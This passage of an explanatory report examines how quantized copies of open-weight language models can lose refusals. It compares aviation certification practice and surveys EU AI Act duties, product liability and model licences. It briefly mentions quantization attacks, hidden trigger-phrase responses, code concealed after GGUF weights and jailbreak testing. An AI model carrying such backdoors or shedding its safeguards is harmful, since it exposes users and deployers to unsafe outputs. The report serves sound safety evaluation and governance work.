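| IMP-08 | Run the test data on the inference model and explain any divergence | Repeat the reference checkpoint's safety tests |
| IMP-10 | Test the inference model in adverse conditions | Try jailbreaks and unusual inputs |
| IMP-11 | Verify the requirements with the model installed in its system | Test with the real system prompt and tools |

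Under Issue 02, an applicant can make an optimization while preparing the model for the aircraft if the model's behaviour stays within the agreed tolerances. Otherwise, the applicant has to move the optimization back to the learning stage and assess it there. The list of changes that can qualify as harmless includes a switch to fixed-point numbers, so the decision depends on the measured effect rather than the technique. Under such a rule, a Q8_0 file that matched the reference might pass, while an AWQ copy that had lost many of its refusals would go back to the learning stage.

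Attackers can also exploit a verifier that assumes a different computing environment from the one in production, according to slides on neural network verification from Continental (2026), a German car-parts company. Doing the complete verification on the target platform avoids this problem, and EASA waives the platform comparison for applicants who do so.

These objectives are not yet binding, and Issue 02 leaves large language models for later work. It also notes that existing guidance on aircraft hardware doesn't account for the peculiarities of the graphics processors that many of these models run on. But EASA's plan for its AI rules, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, uses Issue 02 as the basis. EASA published its first proposal in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March and that EASA had not published its responses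 by September. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

EASA also released a proposed Issue 03 for comment in June 2026. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that may operate without a person present (EASA, 2026).

The industry is writing its own standard for aircraft systems that use machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. At that time, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's project page gives the same target and lists the standard as a draft. EUROCAE is due to publish a document of supporting information in June 2027.

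### Where quantization differs from compilation

A compiler is supposed to preserve what a program does, so a single wrong result proves a fault. Quantization only approximates the original model, so a good copy will still change some outputs. Even in Kaya's 8-bit copies, some individual safety verdicts changed while the overall rates barely moved. An evaluator therefore has to decide how much change is acceptable, which engineers testing a compiler's output seldom need to do.

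Tracing the output back to its source is also much less informative for a model. In ordinary rounding, each stored integer comes from one known weight. A checker could trace every integer in a file and find nothing unexplained, even if the model had lost most of its refusals, because the harm comes from the combined effect of many small changes that each look correct.

Aircraft software also has written requirements that engineers can test it against. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025) explain in *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that machine learning infers a function from data, instead of programmers writing it from requirements. EASA acknowledges that this makes the behaviour hard to specify fully. In aviation, engineers can limit the problem by defining an operational design domain, the conditions under which the model must work as expected. *Formulating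 a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes this domain as a key part of the developer's case for the system. For a camera system that helps pilots land, the domain could be certain runways, heights and weather conditions. A general chatbot accepts any text in any language, so nobody can define an equally useful domain for it.

An organization with a narrower use can still write some requirements. A bank might specify that its agent never makes a payment without the customer's confirmation, and then test the quantized model against that rule. The bank would have a clear definition of failure, but no complete list of the situations in which the model might fail.

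Structural coverage has no accepted equivalent for language models. In an ordinary language model, nearly every weight in the main layers helps produce every token, so a single prompt would achieve almost full coverage. In the array example, engineers could examine the object code and find a branch that the test had not reached. Measuring coverage would not reveal a hidden response to a trigger phrase in the same way, because the response uses the same weights as ordinary conversation.

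Researchers have tried measuring neuron coverage instead, the share of a network's units that respond strongly to at least one test. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada et al., 2020) found that test sets with higher neuron coverage detected fewer defects and contained inputs that were less natural. The networks it studied were much smaller than language models, but the result is a good reason not to treat neuron coverage as evidence of thorough testing.

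Some large models, including Kimi K3, divide most of their weights into groups called experts and use only a few experts for each token. A tester could at least check that the test prompts activated every expert, though this would still leave most of the model's possible behaviour unexamined.

### Which practices carry over

| Aviation practice | Counterpart for a quantized model | Does it carry over? |
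|---|---|---|
| Test the executable program on the target computer | Test the deployed artifact in its own runtime | Yes |
| Check again after a compiler change | Retest after a change of quantization type, importance matrix or runtime | Yes |
| Verify code that the compiler added | Inspect the chat template, metadata and any data after the weights | Only for parts that people can read |
| Qualify the tool | Qualify the quantizer | Only as evidence that it rounds as designed |
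| Prove that the translation preserves behaviour | Prove that outputs stay within a tolerance | Not yet for language models |
| Use a second, independent compiler | Repeat the quantization with an independent quantizer | Yes, against a tampered tool or file |
| Measure structural coverage | None accepted | No |

The aviation practices that carry over best don't require a theory of how the translation works. An evaluator can test a quantized model without knowing which rounding errors matter, just as engineers can test a compiled program without knowing how the compiler optimized it. The evaluator's tests are weaker because they lack complete requirements and a measure of coverage. Still, the case for testing the deployed file is at least as strong as the case for testing object code, since quantization is expected to change behaviour and compilation is not.

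Matching the amount of testing to the possible harm, as aviation does, also suits language models. DO-178C requires developers to check for code added by the compiler only where a failure could be catastrophic. Someone who uses a quantized model to suggest recipes may reasonably run only a smoke test. A company that lets the same file control payments needs to test its safety directly with the real tools, and needs a reason to trust the original checkpoint.

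Testing the reference checkpoint is still useful when the quantized copy is tested too, just as source-code reviews are still necessary when object code is tested. Under EASA's guidance, the applicant evaluates the trained model, runs the same test data on the inference model, and explains any divergence. For an open-weight model, different people usually carry out these steps, so whoever quantizes the model may have no reference answers to compare with.

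## Who is responsible in law for a quantized copy

Several parties may share legal responsibility for a quantized copy of an open-weight model. Suppose a developer releases an 8-billion-parameter model under the Apache 2.0 licence. A volunteer quantizes it to Q4_K_M and uploads the file to Hugging Face, and a Dutch business builds a customer-service chatbot on it. The quantized copy complies with many requests that the reference checkpoint refused in the developer's tests. Each party's obligations depend partly on EU legislation and partly on guidance that does not bind the courts.

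### Who counts as the provider

The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose AI models and another for AI systems, which are products, such as chatbots, that contain a model. According to the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, the model rules bind only the "provider". The provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name or trademark, even free of charge.

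The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) explains how the Commission interprets these rules. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines. As a rough test, it treats a language model as general-purpose if training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. Models with 8 billion parameters usually exceed that, so the developer in the example is a provider. Under the guidelines, the provider is the developer who uploads a model, so Hugging Face, which hosts the repository, is not one.

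The guidelines mention quantization by name only once, as one of the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. The Commission therefore treats everything a provider makes from one large training run as the same model. Qwen's own GGUF files are thus part of the model that Qwen released. The same would be true if Qwen hired a curator to make them, because the rule also covers work done on the provider's behalf. A volunteer who acts independently is a "downstream modifier" and falls under a different rule.

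### One third of the training compute

In the Commission's view, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' indicative criterion for such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

To estimate training compute, the guidelines suggest the formula

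C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. One of their examples has 1.54 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens, which gives 1.66 × 10²³ operations. A third of that is 5.5 × 10²², so a modifier would have to train the model on another 6 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

Simple rounding involves no training at all. Suppose the volunteer also computes an importance matrix by running 100,000 tokens of sample text through the model. Running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, so this step takes

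2 × (1.54 × 10⁹) × 10⁵ ≈ 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations

The threshold is about 180 million times higher. Even these operations may not count toward it, because for most models the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the weights.

If a modifier can't find out or estimate the compute used to train the original model, the threshold is fixed at a third of 10²³ FLOP for most models and a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk. Ordinary quantization uses far less compute than either.

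The European Commission chose a compute threshold because it expects modifications above it to use a lot of new data and noticeably change the model. It acknowledges that few modifications meet the threshold today. Compute is a poor guide to safety, since Egashira and colleagues' attacks used very little of it, as did the changes that made Kadadekar's copies lose refusals.

### When refusals change but compute does not

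Because the criterion is only indicative, a modification that uses little compute could still count as a significant change. Lawyers at DLA Piper take this view in Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), reporting that they have seen organizations materially change a model's capabilities with far less than a third of its original compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is stricter, stating that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they exceed one third of the original compute.

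Even under the broader reading, lost refusals do not fit the test well, because a copy that answers harmful requests has not become more general or more capable. The Act also limits "systemic risk" to risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and presumes a model has those capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The volunteer's 8-billion-parameter copy would therefore probably not count as a significant change, however many refusals it had lost.

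The argument is stronger for a model that already has systemic risk, since losing its safeguards could increase that risk. An uploader who became the provider of such a copy would have to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft, and few volunteers could do all of this.

The original developer of a systemic-risk model might also have a duty to consider quantized copies. The European Commission justifies the one-third threshold partly by arguing that a developer can't reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the risk. But any developer who releases open weights can foresee that people will quantize them, and the duty to assess systemic risk lasts throughout the model's lifecycle. This is an inference from the guidelines, which don't expressly require developers to test other people's copies.

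The guidelines don't state who is responsible for changes below the threshold. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) infers that the original provider remains responsible, even for changes someone else made, unless the modifier markets the modified model under its own name or trademark. It is unclear how this exception would apply to a repository name such as "vessl/Kimi-K3-W4AFP8", which contains both the converter's name and the original model's.

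A simpler defence for the volunteer may be that the Act covers models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", and sharing files as a hobby may not count as one. Charging nothing is not enough to show that the activity is non-commercial, because a company can supply a free model commercially.

DLA Piper also concludes that a quantized version inherits the compute of the original, so it remains a general-purpose model although the file is smaller. The Commission's annex does not discuss quantized versions, but its instruction to providers to count the compute behind existing weights that they build into a model supports this conclusion. DLA Piper makes the same claim about distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one, but the annex weighs against that claim because it excludes the compute used to train the larger model.

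### What the open-source exemption removes

Providers normally have to keep technical documentation that includes their evaluation results, and give information to businesses that build on the model. Providers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from both duties, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The developer in the example may therefore have no duty under the model rules to document any safety test, even of the reference checkpoint.

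To qualify, the developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information about how to use the model. According to the European Commission's guidelines, that information should cover the model's capabilities and limitations and, where applicable, the appropriate configuration for its intended uses. A developer could partly meet this requirement by publishing the correct chat template and sampler settings. The Commission does not ask for results at each precision.

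The exemption also makes it harder for developers to keep track of copies. Orrick advises providers to use contracts that require modifiers to report their changes. But an exempt developer has to let anyone modify the model freely, so it could lose the exemption by putting a reporting duty in the licence. The Commission allows proportionate safety restrictions on particular uses.

### The 2026 amendments and enforcement

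The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes delays to the rules for high-risk systems and several simplifications, but mentions no change to the test for modifiers. It also describes a new ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems placed on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such images, and companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply. A company that sells an image generator could therefore be at risk of breaching the ban if it relied on safeguards that compression had weakened.

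The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that it can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market, and fine the provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission relies mainly on technical discussions with companies and keeps its formal powers for cases where those fail. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

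Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission treats all of a provider's versions from one training run as the same model, so a developer that published a new 4-bit file of its own 2024 model this month would normally have until August 2027 too.

### The business that builds on the copy

The Dutch business is the provider of an AI system. The law firm CMS concludes in *General-purpose AI models* that a company does not become the provider of a model by lightly fine-tuning it and offering it in a chatbot under its own brand. The same reasoning should apply to a company that uses a quantized copy.

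For an ordinary customer-service chatbot, the Act requires little beyond telling people that they are talking to an AI. The provider of a high-risk system, such as one that ranks job applicants, must manage risks, keep logs, arrange human oversight and, before selling the system, show that it meets the Act's requirements. These duties apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in sensitive areas such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to safety components in regulated products.

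The high-risk rules come closest to requiring a test of the deployed file, because they apply to the complete system instead of the model alone. A provider could hardly show that its system was accurate and robust using test results from a different version of the weights. The European Commission also says that a substantial modification can require a new conformity assessment. Whether a company needed one after replacing 16-bit weights with a 4-bit file would depend partly on how much the system's behaviour changed.

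A business can also become the provider of a model without intending to. Under the European Commission's guidelines, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU market, a business that builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU counts as the model's provider. Using a volunteer's quantized copy would not change this. Meta, for example, does not license the multimodal models in its Llama 4 family to companies based in the EU. Whether this exclusion is clear enough is debatable, because Meta still lets people in the EU use other companies' products that contain the models.

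### Requiring evaluations to state the precision

Ferrara found stereotypes in about a quarter of a compressed model's open-ended answers. He proposed that evaluations record the precision and configuration of the model tested, because a certificate that omits the precision may describe a different version from the one people use. He also recommended that evaluations used for certification include longer, open-ended answers in more than one language. Ferrara is wary of rules that require a particular fix, because asking a model to reason before answering roughly halved the stereotyping in some model families and had no effect in others.

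Two existing frameworks come close to this proposal without requiring it. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk, companies should evaluate a model under conditions that match its expected use, such as equivalent tools and supporting software. A company could reasonably include numerical precision among those conditions, but the Code does not specifically require it.

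California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to "frontier developers", meaning developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report when they release a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must state the model's supported languages and intended uses, among other things, but the law does not list numerical precision as required content. The largest developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. A volunteer who only quantizes such a model has not trained it, so is not a frontier developer under the law.

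Ferrara's proposal would take almost no effort, since evaluators already know what they tested. But a developer could comply by writing "bfloat16" on its report and never testing a compressed copy. The report would be more transparent, but users would know no more about the file they run. A precision label also doesn't identify a file, so an evaluator would need to give the file's hash as well.

A stricter rule could require developers to test the versions they publish or host themselves, and make businesses responsible for testing the files they choose. Small companies might object to the cost.

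### Product liability and cybersecurity

The one-third rule applies only to the AI Act and does not protect anyone from a claim for damages. The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software, including AI systems. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so the volunteer would normally be safe from a claim under it. The business could face a claim, because a company that builds free software into a commercial product is liable if a defect in that software makes the product defective and causes harm.

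A developer that supplied the model commercially could also face a claim as the maker of a defective component. But it has a defence if the defect probably arose after it released the model. Tests showing that the reference checkpoint refused the harmful request would support that defence. They would do little to defend the business that sold a product containing the quantized copy.

Where national law allows this defence, the business could argue that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. The defence might work for an attack that needed a secret trigger phrase. It would be much harder to use if the model had stopped refusing harmful requests, because an ordinary safety test of the file could have revealed that.

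The directive covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination. Someone whose agent made an unwanted payment, or who received a stereotyped answer, would need to rely on another law.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of software and connected devices. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026, and most of the other duties apply from 11 December 2027. The Act excludes open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and hosting software in an open repository doesn't by itself count as putting it on the market. Manufacturers must take due care when using other people's components, including free ones. For a GGUF file, due care could reasonably include reading the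 chat template and checking for a program hidden after the weights. A drop in refusals is harder to describe as a security flaw.

Both laws clearly cover a finished application. They may not cover a bare weights file, because it is mostly numbers and it is debatable whether that counts as software.

### What the licences require

A licence determines whether the volunteer may share the copy and what they must tell its users. The table compares four common sets of terms. The Llama column describes the licence for Llama 3.1 and later versions. Google's Gemma terms apply to Gemma 3 and earlier models, while Gemma 4 uses Apache 2.0.

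| | Apache 2.0 | MIT | Llama | Gemma 3 and earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May people share modified copies? | Yes | Yes | Yes, under Meta's terms | Yes, under Google's terms |
| Notices | Include the licence, keep existing notices and mark changed files | Keep the copyright and licence text | Include the licence and Meta's notice, and display "Built with Llama" | Include the terms and Google's notice, and mark changed files |
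| Naming | No trademark rights, except to describe the origin | No rule | A new model based on Llama must have a name that begins with "Llama" | No trademark rights |
| Restrictions on use | None | None | Acceptable use policy, and a separate licence for companies with over 700 million monthly users | Prohibited use policy, which must be passed on to later users |
| Warranty | None | None | None | None |

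None of these licences requires the volunteer to test the quantized copy or to disclose the quantization type, the sample text or the software used. Apache 2.0 and the older Gemma terms require the volunteer to state that the file has changed, but not how, and MIT doesn't require even that. Llama's naming rule at least lets users recognize that a model is derived from Llama.

The licence also affects the developer's duties under the AI Act. The European Commission lists limits on the number of users among the terms that disqualify a licence from the open-source exemption. Llama's 700-million-user limit appears to be such a term, so Meta would have to document its evaluations of Llama models. Alibaba could avoid that duty for a Qwen model released under Apache 2.0 if the model met the exemption's other conditions and posed no systemic risk.

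All four sets of terms provide the model "as is", so none guarantees that it is safe. Such a disclaimer can limit what a business recovers from the developer or the volunteer, but it can't remove an injured person's rights under the Product Liability Directive, which does not let companies exclude their liability by contract.
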